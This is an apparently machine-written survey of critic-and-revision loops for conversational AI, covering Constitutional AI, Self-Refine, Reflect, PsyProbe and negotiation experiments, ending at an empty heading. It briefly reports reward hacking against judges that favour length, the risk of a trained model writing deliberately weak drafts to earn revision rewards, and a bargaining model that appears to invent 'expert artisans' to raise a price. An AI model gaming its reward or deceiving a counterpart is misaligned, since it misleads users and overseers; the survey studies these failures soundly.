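# Self-improvement loops with automated critics for conversational AI

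## What a critic loop for conversation consists of

A critic loop is a method for improving a language model's text. One model writes a first version, a critic (another model, or the same model with different instructions) explains in words what is wrong with it, and the first model tries again. In conversational systems, the text may be a single reply or a whole dialogue, and developers either send the improved version to the user or train the model on it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that research on such verbal feedback grew from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred by 2026.

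Suppose a man tells a health chatbot, "I've woken up with a headache every day for two weeks." The chatbot drafts a reply, "Try drinking more water, and take a mild painkiller if you need one." The critic responds: "This gives advice before finding anything out. Two weeks of morning headaches can mean carbon monoxide in the home. Ask where the headache gets better and whether anyone else has it." The chatbot then revises its reply to, "Does it ease when you leave the house? And does anyone you live with have headaches too?"

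### The parts, and how to write down a gain

The chatbot here is the generator, and its second attempt is the revision. During development, a simulated user usually takes the man's place. This is a language model that answers from a vignette, a written case containing the symptoms, the patient's background and the correct diagnosis. A judge is a model that scores a dialogue or picks the better of two. A developer can use one model as both critic and judge by giving it two prompts, but the two outputs have different uses. A score of 2 out of 5 ranks the painkiller reply below a better one but contains no hint about carbon monoxide. One model can fill every role. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations, in which a single model played the doctor, the patient, the critic and a moderator that decided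 when the conversation was over.

A compact notation comes from Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, who devised it for creative writing and research reports. It fits dialogue equally well. The context is x (the man's message, or the vignette), the first output is y₀, the critique is c and the revision is y₁. If Q(y) stands for the true quality of an output, the gain from the loop is

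G = average over all cases of [Q(y₁) − Q(y₀)].

Developers can't observe Q, which for the headache reply would have to include whether the man found the faulty boiler in time. They therefore use a measured score S from a judge or human raters instead. Suppose S(y) = Q(y) + e(y), where e is the rater's error. The measured gain then equals G plus the average of e(y₁) − e(y₀). If a judge overrates every reply by the same amount, the errors cancel and the measured gain is still correct. But if it overrates replies for something that revisions tend to add, such as length or expressions of sympathy, S rises whether or not Q does. Training against such a judge can widen the gap between S and Q, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

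An average also hides the cases that revision made worse. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed individual answers through a second pass in 29 models. The tasks were question answering, where right and wrong are clear, so the change in accuracy is exactly the number of repaired answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the total. A small Llama model from Meta, tested on school mathematics problems, repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. A large Llama model, tested on yes/no reading questions, also repaired 35% and spoiled only 5%. Yet the small model gained 25.5 percentage points and the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started with only 17% of its answers right and had few to spoil, while the large one started with 89%. If dialogue behaves in the same way, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't,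 a loop that helped a weak chatbot may well hurt a strong one.

A real gain does not prove that the critique caused it. Kim and colleagues point out that a capable model may improve its text on the second pass while ignoring the comment, so a careful study also needs a second attempt with no critique in the prompt. The unrevised baseline must also be a serious effort. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the early work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many experiments handicapped y₀. If only the correcting step can search the web, G partly measures the benefit of web search.

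### Four uses of a critic

Developers can put the critic between the draft and the user, who then sees only the revised reply, y₁. AMIE did this during live consultations, rewriting its draft at each turn against criteria such as factual accuracy, empathy and avoiding repetition. This takes extra computation while the user waits. It also doesn't change the model, so the same faults remain in later conversations.

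A critic can also read a finished dialogue and have the generator start over. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two models haggle over the price of a balloon. A third model read the transcript and made three suggestions to one player. That player then bargained again, with the transcript and suggestions in its prompt, against an opponent whose memory the researchers had wiped. Here y₀ and y₁ are whole conversations. The method needs a simulated user because a real customer would remember the first round, and a recorded buyer's answers would no longer fit once the seller said something new. The simulated user may also happen to be easier the second time, so only an average over many replays can separate luck from improvement.

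The critic's output can also be used for training. The simplest method discards y₀ and c and fine-tunes the model to produce y₁ directly. Other methods keep both versions and train the model to prefer y₁, or use a judge to remove bad dialogues before training. Tayal and colleagues order these methods by how much of the critique's language they keep, from training that includes the full comment to training that uses only a preference between two texts. They also warn that when one model both writes the candidates and selects among them, its biases can grow with each round.

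Reinforcement learning reduces the critic's verdict to a number. Strictly speaking, the critic is then a judge, and there may be no revision. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) had a medical model make several independent attempts at the same simulated consultation. A judge gave each complete attempt one score between −3 and 3, and training made the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They scored whole consultations because, they argue, feedback on single turns cannot teach a model when to stop taking a history and start investigating. That seems right, since an interview can be aimless even if each question in it is good.

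Tu and colleagues describe these uses as an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop generates a dialogue, criticises it and runs it again without changing the model's weights. The outer loop fine-tunes the model on the improved dialogues, then restarts the inner loop with the new model. Improvements from the inner loop last only while the critique is in the prompt. The outer loop makes them persist, along with any mistakes the critic missed or introduced.

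*Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) describes a system for fictional characters in which a correction made during a conversation affects only that conversation. The system makes lasting changes by editing the character's written instructions, and only after checking the changes on separate validation scenarios. It also keeps a final set of scenarios outside the loop, on the grounds that any test used to choose between versions becomes part of the training.

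### Why developers simulate, and why Go was easier

Real conversations are an alternative source of training data, but Tu and colleagues found them insufficient even with 98,919 transcripts of visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years. Real talk is full of interruptions, slang, sarcasm and references to things that aren't in the transcript. The collection also covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, whereas each round of simulation produced dialogues about 5,230 conditions. In most other fields, developers would have far less data to start from. Even a clean transcript records only one course of a conversation, so it doesn't show how the patient would have answered a question the doctor forgot to ask.

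The hope behind simulation comes in large part from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that knew only the rules, began with random moves and played against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The rules determined the score of each finished game, which was −1 for a loss, +1 for a win and, in chess and shogi, 0 for a draw. In the notation above, Q of a finished game was therefore known exactly and took virtually no computation.

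Conversations have no rule for deciding who won. Fu and colleagues, who modeled their work on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, chose haggling because the price is an easy result to measure. Most conversations don't produce a price, and ResidencyRL instead uses a judge's ratings on 26 scales, covering matters from diagnosis to tone. The developers decided how much each scale should count, though reasonable doctors could have weighted them differently.

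Delay makes this worse. In the headache case, if the chatbot never asks who else is ill, the next ten turns may still be courteous and sensible. The harm appears only when the chatbot diagnoses a tension headache, or later, when the man goes back to bed. A losing move in Go can also come many moves before the defeat, but AlphaZero had a reliable final result and enough games to trace defeats back to their causes. A conversational system has to work out which turn was at fault from a verdict that may itself be mistaken. The opponents also differ, because a copy of a Go program actually plays Go, while a language model playing a patient only imitates a patient.

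### What information the critic has

Critics differ most in the information they get. Some read only the same text as the generator, while others also get information such as search results, the output of a program or the correct diagnosis from the vignette. In the headache case, a critic with only the text can detect that the draft gives advice too early. Whether it also raises carbon monoxide as a possible cause depends on its medical knowledge, which is the same as the generator's if both are the same model.

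Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no study had reliably shown prompted models correcting themselves in general tasks just by rereading their answers. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to it, such as those where a model can split its answer into pieces and check each one. Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them on logic, reasoning and word games, and rereading improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark. The gain depended heavily on the task. Rereading removed about two thirds of the errors on logical formulas, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It helped little or not at all on film recommendations, and sometimes made the results worse. In the word game Codenames, one model replaced its clue about 99% of the time and scored lower as a result. Zhang's results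 are worse, with revision lowering accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions.

By rereading the conversation, a critic can check whether a reply repeats an earlier question. It is harder to check whether the reply was kind or pursued the right suspicion, just as it is hard to check whether a film recommendation is good.

Giving the critic the correct answer makes up for gaps in its knowledge, but the model it advises may still fail to use the feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a feedback model see the correct solutions to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and gave other models up to ten attempts with its advice. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the advice made possible. On competition mathematics, even the best models fell 15 to 25% short, and most of the remaining errors came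 from models failing to act on clear and accurate feedback. These were models of early 2025, and later ones may use feedback better. The experiment also needed a filter to remove the final answer whenever the feedback model revealed it. A medical critic that has the diagnosis can leak it in the same way, making the revised doctor model seem more capable than it is.

Kamoi and colleagues class critics with access to the correct answer as unrealistic, since no such answer exists when a real user asks a question. This objection is fair for live correction but much weaker for training, where the written case is needed only while the model learns. In ResidencyRL, the judge sees the full case, while the medical model has to learn the details by questioning a simulated patient. One such patient, a woman with swollen lips, is instructed to mention only "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks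 for its name. The judge already knows that the pill is lisinopril and that it caused the swelling. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) examines a related setup, in which a frozen copy of a model sees the worked solution and scores the attempts of a student copy that sees only the problem. The paper cautions that even if the student ends up better than the original model, this does not show that the worked solution caused the improvement.

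When a chatbot edits a reply to a real person, the critic has the conversation so far and any search tool or written guidelines the developers have attached to it, but no vignette to consult.

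## Revising one reply at a time: Constitutional AI, Self-Refine and PsyProbe

Early work on critics dealt mostly with single replies and did not simulate what the user would say next. Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022, and Self-Refine, which followed in March 2023, set the pattern. Constitutional AI used the revised replies as training data, while Self-Refine involved no training. Both ran on models much weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. Developers still use both designs, but it is still unclear whether the criticism improves replies more than a second attempt without it would.

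### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful replies. They started from an Anthropic model trained only to be helpful, which therefore tended to help with harmful requests too. They replaced the human labels with 16 short principles, the "constitution", which they admit they chose ad hoc.

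Each run begins with a message meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, the message asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that will do it. The researchers then draw a principle at random and use its instruction to ask the same model to identify ways in which the reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model answers that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers next ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the plan. This revision replaces the original reply, the researchers draw another principle, and the cycle repeats until there are four revisions. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so the prompt also contained worked examples of both.

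Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts. They then took a model trained only to predict text and fine-tuned it on the revisions from all four rounds, but not on the critiques. They also included a large set of ordinary helpful answers in the training data so that the model would stay useful.

The researchers scored the revisions with models trained on human choices between pairs of replies. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they thought the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones did little. They also warn that such models become less reliable at high scores, so the apparent progress in later rounds may be partly an artefact.

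Some loss of helpfulness is desirable here, since a reply that explains how to steal wifi is helpful to the person asking. But crowdworkers who chatted with the models also found the fine-tuned model less helpful, though more harmless, than the one that had written its training data. It scored lower on both measures than a model that Anthropic had trained with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method surpassed that model on harmlessness only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a language model judged pairs of replies. Its best-known result therefore depends at least as much on these judgments as on the critiques.

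*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the method on Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, and found the same trade-off. Harmlessness improved by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9%. The trained model also showed signs of model collapse, in which a model gets worse after training on model-written text. The paper attributes this to the poor quality of the small model's revisions and suggests having a stronger model check them before training.

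Bai and colleagues also tested whether a written critique is necessary. They had models of several sizes rewrite replies without one, then compared the harmlessness scores. Small models did better with a critique. In large models, the critiqued versions always scored higher, but the difference was barely noticeable. The researchers kept the critique anyway because it gives people some view of the model's reasoning.

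This result is weaker evidence against critics than it seems, because the rewriting instruction already told the model to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. Even the condition without a critique therefore gave the model a fairly complete list of what might be wrong, and large models could apply that list to a particular reply without writing a critique first. The test had no condition in which the model simply answered the question again, and a model trained only to be helpful would probably have recommended the wifi app a second time.

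The critiques were often inaccurate. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and only the first of four rounds of revision adds anything the user needs. In that round, the model criticizes the tips it gave, then advises against theft as unethical and unlawful and mentions food banks. In the second critique, it calls this reply perfect, but the procedure requires a revision anyway, and the model changes little beyond the wording. In the third, it says the reply should mention that theft is illegal, which the reply already does. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although no children appear in the conversation, and the final version no longer mentions the law.

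### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the loop to improve a reply before anyone sees it. Tayal and colleagues credit them with formalising a pattern that Constitutional AI had introduced. One model M works under three prompts, for drafting, feedback and rewriting. With x, y and c as before and t counting the rounds,

cₜ = M(x, yₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ).

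The rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Examples in the feedback prompt show the critic how to point to a particular phrase and propose a specific change.

For conversation, the critic comments on ten qualities, such as relevance, safety and understanding of the user, and gives each up to three points. In one example, someone says they are very interested in playing table tennis, and the draft reply calls it a great way to socialise and stay active. The critic gives the draft 20 out of 30 and criticises it for containing no information about the game. The new version recommends beginners' tutorials on YouTube and asks whether the person has ever tried the sport. This reply is more informative, but the question is odd because the person has just said they are interested in playing.

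After up to three rounds, the system returns the revision with the highest total score from the critic. It never returns the first draft, even if that draft was good enough.

Madaan and colleagues had an automatic judge compare each model's revised reply with its first draft in 342 conversations, and had people do the same in 100. The drafting prompt already asked for the ten qualities, so the first draft was a fair baseline in that respect. They also ran the loop on 1,319 school math problems.

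| Model | Automatic judge's preference: revised / first draft | Human preference: revised / first draft / equal | Mathematics problems solved: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% / 36.4% | 36 / 23 / 41 | 64.1% / 64.1% |
| ChatGPT | 59.9% / 40.1% | 48 / 18 / 50 | 74.8% / 75.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.6% / 25.4% | 54 / 16 / 30 | 92.9% / 93.1% |

The paper presents GPT-4's dialogue result as a gain of 49.2 points. This is the gap between the revised and original replies' shares of a single vote, 74.6% to 25.4%, so the revised replies finished 24.6 points above an even split. That is still a clear win, and people also preferred the revised replies, choosing them 77% of the time for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-3.5 when ties are excluded. The human figures for ChatGPT add up to 116, so at least one of them must be wrong.

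The human judges were the researchers themselves, who did not know which replies had been revised. The automatic judge was GPT-4 according to the main text but a version of GPT-3.5 according to the appendix on dialogue. Either model would have been judging its own writing in one row of the table. The human and automatic judges both used the same ten qualities that the critic had scored. The revised replies were also generally more elaborate, so some of the preference may have been for longer replies.

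The loop barely improved results on mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback as critic was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. GPT-3.5's gain rose from zero to 4.8 points once the researchers flagged the wrong answers for the system.

The mathematics results differ from those in dialogue partly because they are measured differently. A head-to-head vote can reflect a small improvement in style, while the solve rate changes only when a wrong answer becomes right or the reverse. The tasks also differ, because a critic can nearly always suggest a way to make a reply more engaging, while a mathematics critic has to find an error if there is one and not invent one if there isn't.

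Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of the dialogue revisions more closely and found incorrect feedback in 25% and generic feedback in 30%. The rewriting step did not apply good feedback in 25% and introduced a new problem in 20%. Yet they report that the model handled bad feedback successfully 60% of the time. If replies improve even after poor criticism, as they did in Constitutional AI, something other than the criticism probably accounts for part of the improvement. In programming and mathematics, by contrast, the researchers traced 94% of the failures they examined to faulty feedback and only 6% to the model misapplying good feedback. Jiang and colleagues later found roughly the reverse with a critic that had access to the correct solution.

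The loop also needs a reasonably capable model. Vicuna-13B, a weaker chatbot, could not follow the feedback format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its answer or invented a conversation.

### Whether a second attempt would have done as well

Madaan and colleagues tested rewriting without feedback, but not on dialogue. Their clearest results come from a task in which models made computer programs run faster. ChatGPT succeeded with 23.9% of programs on its first attempt, 24.8% after rewriting without feedback, 26.0% after generic advice to improve efficiency, and 27.5% after specific feedback. The total gain was only 3.6 percentage points, of which 2.7 depended on feedback, and generic advice was enough to produce 1.2 of those 2.7. Rewriting without feedback failed completely on another task, which was to turn positive reviews negative or negative reviews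 positive. The researchers also had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and people preferred the refined output to all four.

More recent experiments cast doubt on the critic's value. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several methods, including Self-Refine, with simply drawing more answers, using the same number of generated tokens (the word fragments that models produce) for each. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method did significantly better than repeated sampling, and six did significantly worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) showed small programming models their failed program with either the real results of running it or an uninformative placebo. The real results made no detectable difference. The two smaller models also solved 6 to 7 percentage points more problems when they started afresh than when they saw the failed program and a placebo.

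*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique improved refinement in most settings, especially for weaker models. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2022.

These results come from reasoning and programming tasks and don't apply directly to conversation. A developer can generate ten programs and keep one that passes its tests, but choosing among ten replies to a worried patient requires a judge, which makes errors of its own. A fair test of a conversational critic would compare its revisions with a judge's pick from several fresh drafts, using the same amount of compute. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Madaan and colleagues ran that test on dialogue, so their results are consistent with either a large or a small effect of the critique.

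### Leaving good replies alone

Revision can spoil a good reply, so *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the critique. The model drafts a reply with a list of principles in its prompt, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. It critiques and revises the draft only if at least one score is below 3.

The researchers tested *Reflect* with twelve deliberately awkward principles, such as avoiding anthropocentrism, and had GPT-4.1 count the violations. The violation rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 47% to 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An adapted version of Self-Refine lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's rate further, to 1.8% after one cycle, but used about twice as many tokens as *Reflect*.

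The methods ranked differently on familiar principles that the model already followed. The violation rate was 0.27% without revision, 0.20% with the check and 0.60% with one cycle of Self-Refine. Rates this low reflect very few violations, so the difference could be chance. It is consistent, though, with Zhang's finding on question answering that a strong model starts with more right answers that revision could spoil than wrong ones it could fix.

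Much the same team has since trained a model to carry out the whole process in one pass, producing a draft, a critique and a final reply. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model when its revision beats its draft. The model could exploit this by writing a bad draft first, so the team also compares each draft with one from the original model and penalises the trained model if its draft loses.

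A judge preferred the trained models to the same models prompted to critique and revise in 67 to 87% of comparisons on principles absent from training. One trained model also beat a replication of Constitutional AI 77% of the time. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to Constitutional AI, which fixes its principles during training, because the test used new ones.

Part of the advantage came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of the time. Among cases where both versions had revised, one model's win rate dropped from 67% to 55%, too close to 50% to be sure of a benefit. Replies were also about twice as long on average, although the win rates changed little when the researchers restricted the comparison by length. Neither this study nor *Reflect* compared revision with writing a fresh draft.

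### PsyProbe: a critic for the question

In *PsyProbe* (January 2026), Park, Kang and colleagues describe a Korean-language counselling system whose critic has a narrower role. They designed the system for the exploration phase of counselling, when the counsellor tries to understand a problem before suggesting solutions. Ordinary chatbots tend to offer comfort and advice at this point, so the researchers focused on getting the system to ask good questions.

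PsyProbe keeps notes under six headings: the presenting problem, what recently triggered it, what keeps it going, long-standing vulnerabilities, sources of strength, and the effect on daily life. After each message it estimates how incomplete each heading is:

gap = 0.40 × (no content) + 0.45 × (weak evidence) + 0.20 × (weak provenance) + 0.15 × (no update this turn).

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the system caps the total at 1. It then writes candidate questions for the headings with the largest gaps. It limits questions about strengths because they can steer the conversation towards solutions too early.

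Next, the system drafts a reply of two to four sentences. The critic receives the draft along with the recent conversation, a one-line summary of the person's concern, the largest gaps and the candidate questions. It checks whether the reply needs a question, whether the draft fits what the person just said, and whether it repeats something from recent turns. It then chooses one of four operations and gives a reason:

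- **Keep** sends the draft as it stands.
- **Add** inserts a question.
- **Replace** swaps the draft's question for another.
- **Remove** deletes the question and leaves the rest of the reply.

To add or replace a question, the system picks one from the candidates it has already written. All four operations act on the question, so the critic cannot repair a cold or mistaken sentence before the question, even if it detects one.

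In the evaluation, 27 people each discussed one personal concern in three sessions of up to 20 minutes: one with PsyProbe running on GPT-4o, one with plain GPT-4o instructed to be an empathic counsellor, and one with a certified human counsellor. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated their willingness to continue at 0.33 for plain GPT-4o, 1.19 for PsyProbe and 1.59 for the human. For naturalness, plain GPT-4o scored 2.87 out of 5, PsyProbe 3.72 and the human 4.19. PsyProbe's empathy score was only slightly higher than plain GPT-4o's, at 3.84 against 3.77, and well below the human's 4.52.

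The certified counsellor rated PsyProbe's understanding of the core issue at 3.37 out of 5 and plain GPT-4o's at 1.15. Questions made up 82% of PsyProbe's utterances, 26% of GPT-4o's and 83% of the counsellor's.

These differences are large, but they are between a whole system, with notes, planning, candidate questions and a critic, and a chatbot that had none of these. The only test that removed the critic also removed the step that writes the candidate questions, so the critic's share of any difference is unknown. The test measured how closely replies resembled what the human counsellor had said to the same message. Without the two components, the similarity score fell from 0.554 to 0.547 on GPT-4o and from 0.538 to 0.521 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such measures cannot assess the quality of a question.

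Because the replacement questions exist before the critic reads the draft, a better control than a second attempt would be a fixed rule that adds the top-ranked candidate question to any draft without one. That rule alone might bring the question rate close to the counsellor's.

### The question that should have come five turns earlier

PsyProbe's gap scores partly address a weakness in the older systems. Constitutional AI critiques the latest reply for harm, and Self-Refine's ten qualities all describe that reply too. A chatbot that should have asked about carbon monoxide five turns ago can therefore still get full marks. A list of gaps shows the omission, so the critic can add the question now. But the critic can't redo the previous five turns or find out how the conversation would have gone if the chatbot had asked earlier. AMIE has the same limit when it revises each turn during a live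 consultation.

One participant's conversations, which Park and colleagues print in full, show how much a series of acceptable replies can miss. The participant was anxious about finding work. The human counsellor asked what they had studied, and learned that they had an engineering degree, had wanted to work in finance since childhood, and now had to learn advanced accounting. PsyProbe followed its six headings and asked about past anxiety, recurring patterns and effects on daily life. Each question looks reasonable next to the message before it, but PsyProbe never asked what the participant was studying, even though they said their anxiety grew when studying went badly.

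PsyProbe also nearly repeated itself. It asked whether a particular event had started the anxiety, and the participant said no. Five replies later it asked which situations triggered the anxiety, and the participant again had nothing very specific to say. The critic checks for repetition only against recent turns. The gap score may have contributed, since an answer of "nothing in particular" can leave a heading looking almost as empty as if the question had not been asked.

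The value of a question also depends on the user's answer, but a critic that edits one reply has to judge the question before the user answers it. A critic with the whole transcript could have detected that the participant's studies kept coming up and that nobody had asked about them.

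## Replaying a whole conversation after criticism: a bargaining game and a booking assistant

In their May 2023 balloon-haggling experiment, Fu and colleagues applied criticism to a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Its models are long superseded, but the developers of AMIE later cited it as a precedent for their simulated consultations. The experiment also included an informative control, in which the player received randomly chosen advice.

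### The balloon game

The seller always opens with "This is a good balloon and its price is $20", and the buyer always replies by asking for it at $10. The researchers scripted both lines so that any sensible deal would fall between the two prices. The rest of the dialogue is unscripted. A moderator, also a language model, uses the last four rounds to classify the bargaining as ongoing, settled or broken down. It recognised breakdowns less reliably than deals, so the researchers kept adding its mistakes to its prompt as worked examples until it was right about 90% of the time.

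When the game ends, the critic gives its three suggestions to the player it advises, who then plays again. The critic and that player use the same model. The opponent is always GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its memory is wiped before the replay.

In one game, Claude-instant, a small model from Anthropic, sold the balloon for $16. The critic told it to stress how rare the balloon was, build rapport, and mention other interested buyers, though the game has only one buyer. In the replay, the seller described high-quality latex "handcrafted by expert artisans" and got $17. It seems to have made up the artisans, but the score is the sale price, so a lie that raises the price counts as an improvement.

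Some models could not play at all. A Cohere model refused $10 for the balloon and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 followed the rules but repeated its offers after receiving criticism. For the three sellers below, the researchers ran 500 games and compared the average price before and after advice.

| Seller | First game | Replay with random human-written tips | Replay with the critic's tips |
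|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude-instant | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

For the random tips, the researchers wrote ten suggestions in advance and gave the seller three at random, regardless of how its first game had gone. Averaged over the three models, these tips raised the price by $1.22, and the critic's tips raised it by $1.20. Fu and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can match human feedback and is easier to produce in bulk. But the critic gained no visible advantage from reading the transcript of the first game.

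The balloon game may give the critic little to diagnose. The opening lines are fixed, price is the only issue, and most advice about selling applies to any round. The critic's suggestions were often textbook techniques, such as splitting the difference or flinching at an offer. When it recommended silence to a GPT-4 buyer, the buyer wrote the word "pause" and then named its price. A chatbot that forgets to ask whether anyone else in the house has a headache has made a more specific mistake, which three random tips on history-taking would probably not cover.

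The researchers also ran no replay without tips, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from advice at all. In the $16 game, the seller responded to the critic by promising to beat its previous price. That target alone might have raised the next price.

Later evidence suggests that a record of past games is not enough to improve play. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain 20 times with their earlier games in the prompt. Performance mostly stayed flat between the first five games and the last five. This experiment is not quite the missing control, because both players could learn from past games, whereas only one could in the balloon game.

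Buying was harder than selling for the weaker models. After criticism, Claude-instant and GPT-3.5-Turbo cut the price they paid by only $0.20 and $0.50, while Claude-v1.3 and GPT-4 cut it by $1.20 and $3.00. The same chart lists the two weaker models' gains as sellers as $1.00 and $1.70, which don't match the table above, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

### Higher prices and fewer deals

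Fu and colleagues then ran 200 games of five rounds each, with new criticism after every round. This is harder because each improved price becomes the one to beat. As a seller, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept improving over several rounds, while Claude-instant improved once and stopped. As buyers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo kept getting lower prices, Claude-v1.3 levelled off after three rounds, and Claude-instant never improved. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say only GPT-4 improved over all five rounds.

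As sellers raised their prices, more of their negotiations ended without a deal. Buyers who got better prices also ran a higher risk of ending without a deal, though GPT-4 got the best prices and still reached agreement relatively often.

Replies also got longer from round to round. Claude-v1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 used its extra words strategically, though GPT-4 may just have been the better negotiator. Scoring by price at least avoids rewarding length directly, which some judges do.

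An average price leaves out the games that produced no price. Let d be the share of games that end in a deal, p the average price in those deals, and r the lowest price at which selling is worthwhile. The seller's average gain per game is

V = d × (p − r).

Whether tougher bargaining earns the seller more depends on r, the balloon's cost, which Fu and colleagues didn't specify. If it is $10, Claude-v1.3's margin on each sale rose from $5.40 to $6.98 after the critic's advice, and its total profit falls if it loses more than 23% of its deals. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose margin rose less, the limit is 11%. If the balloon cost $14 to make, Claude-v1.3 could lose half its deals and still earn more than before.

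The average price can rise when the bargaining hasn't improved. Suppose four balloons sell for $14, $16, $16 and $18, averaging $16. A seller who walks away from the $14 buyer and changes nothing else averages $16.67 and has one balloon left over.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, tested the same kind of critic in bargaining over second-hand goods and did count the failures. Over 188 test cases, ChatGPT reached 72 deals without the critic and 68 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored each deal from 0 at the seller's target price to 1 at the buyer's, and gave every failed negotiation a 0. With the critic, the buyer's average score rose from 0.159 to 0.188, or 18%. Dividing by the deal rate gives the average for completed deals alone, which rose from 0.41 to 0.52, or 25%, so leaving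 out the failures would have exaggerated the gain by about a third.

### The same critic in other conversations

Deng and colleagues also tried the method on emotional support and on teaching Italian, with ChatGPT playing the user and judging whether the conversation had reached its goal. Successful support conversations rose from 100 to 105 out of 130, but successful lessons fell from 78 to 69 out of 113. ChatGPT already taught well without help, and every other prompting method they tried also made its teaching worse.

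In the bargaining test, advice before each turn worked better than advice after the whole conversation. A method that consulted an "expert" model before every reply reached 85 deals and a score of 0.261. Deng and colleagues argue that comments on a finished dialogue can't adjust the strategy as the next one unfolds. A seller told "don't give in too early" still has to judge what counts as too early in a new conversation. The study's purpose was to promote a rival method, a small trained model that picks the next bargaining move. It did best, with 115 deals and a score of 0.338.

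The critic did better in a used-car negotiation. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated seller a minimum price of $12,500 and a simulated buyer a maximum of $13,500. Across 100 games in each condition, the average price was $12,984 without criticism and $12,788 when the buyer had replayed the negotiation with three suggestions. The buyer's share of the $1,000 between the limits rose from 52% to 71%. The difference was only just statistically significant.

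The same team then gave this kind of feedback to people. In the main experiment, 374 participants bargained with a chatbot over a car, received one of two kinds of feedback or none, and then bargained over a summer sublet. Those who got no feedback agreed to pay $7,827 on average. Those who got feedback in the style of Fu and colleagues agreed to pay $7,751, which was not a significant improvement. Those who got feedback from ACE, the team's own coaching system, agreed to pay $7,528.

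ACE checks for eight mistakes that the researchers defined with the help of negotiation instructors. Some can be found with arithmetic. For example, if the seller has already named a price, the buyer's first offer is too high when the midpoint between the two prices is above the buyer's target. ACE points to the sentence with the mistake, explains the problem and supplies a corrected version. It also gives feedback on the buyer's preparation, so the criticism of specific mistakes may not account for all the improvement.

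Shea and colleagues conclude that feedback which helps language models may not help people. Their result also suggests improving a critic by giving it a list of known errors with a test for each, so that it has specific problems to look for. An open request for three suggestions tends to produce general advice. The researchers did not test ACE's feedback on language models, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten random tips in the balloon game.

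Good advice may also depend on the opponent. Liu and colleagues compared seven bargaining styles, including cunning, desperate and fair-minded ones, and found that none was consistently best. They also proved that no single policy in their games is optimal against every opponent. In the balloon game the opponent was always GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a player could have improved by learning how that model tended to bargain. Liu and colleagues' system deliberately uses such tendencies. Before each move, it imitates the current opponent, plays out several possible continuations and chooses the most profitable one. Because this replay happens during the conversation, the method suits real customers, who would remember the first attempt if the conversation were restarted.

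### DarwinTOD: storing the lessons as text

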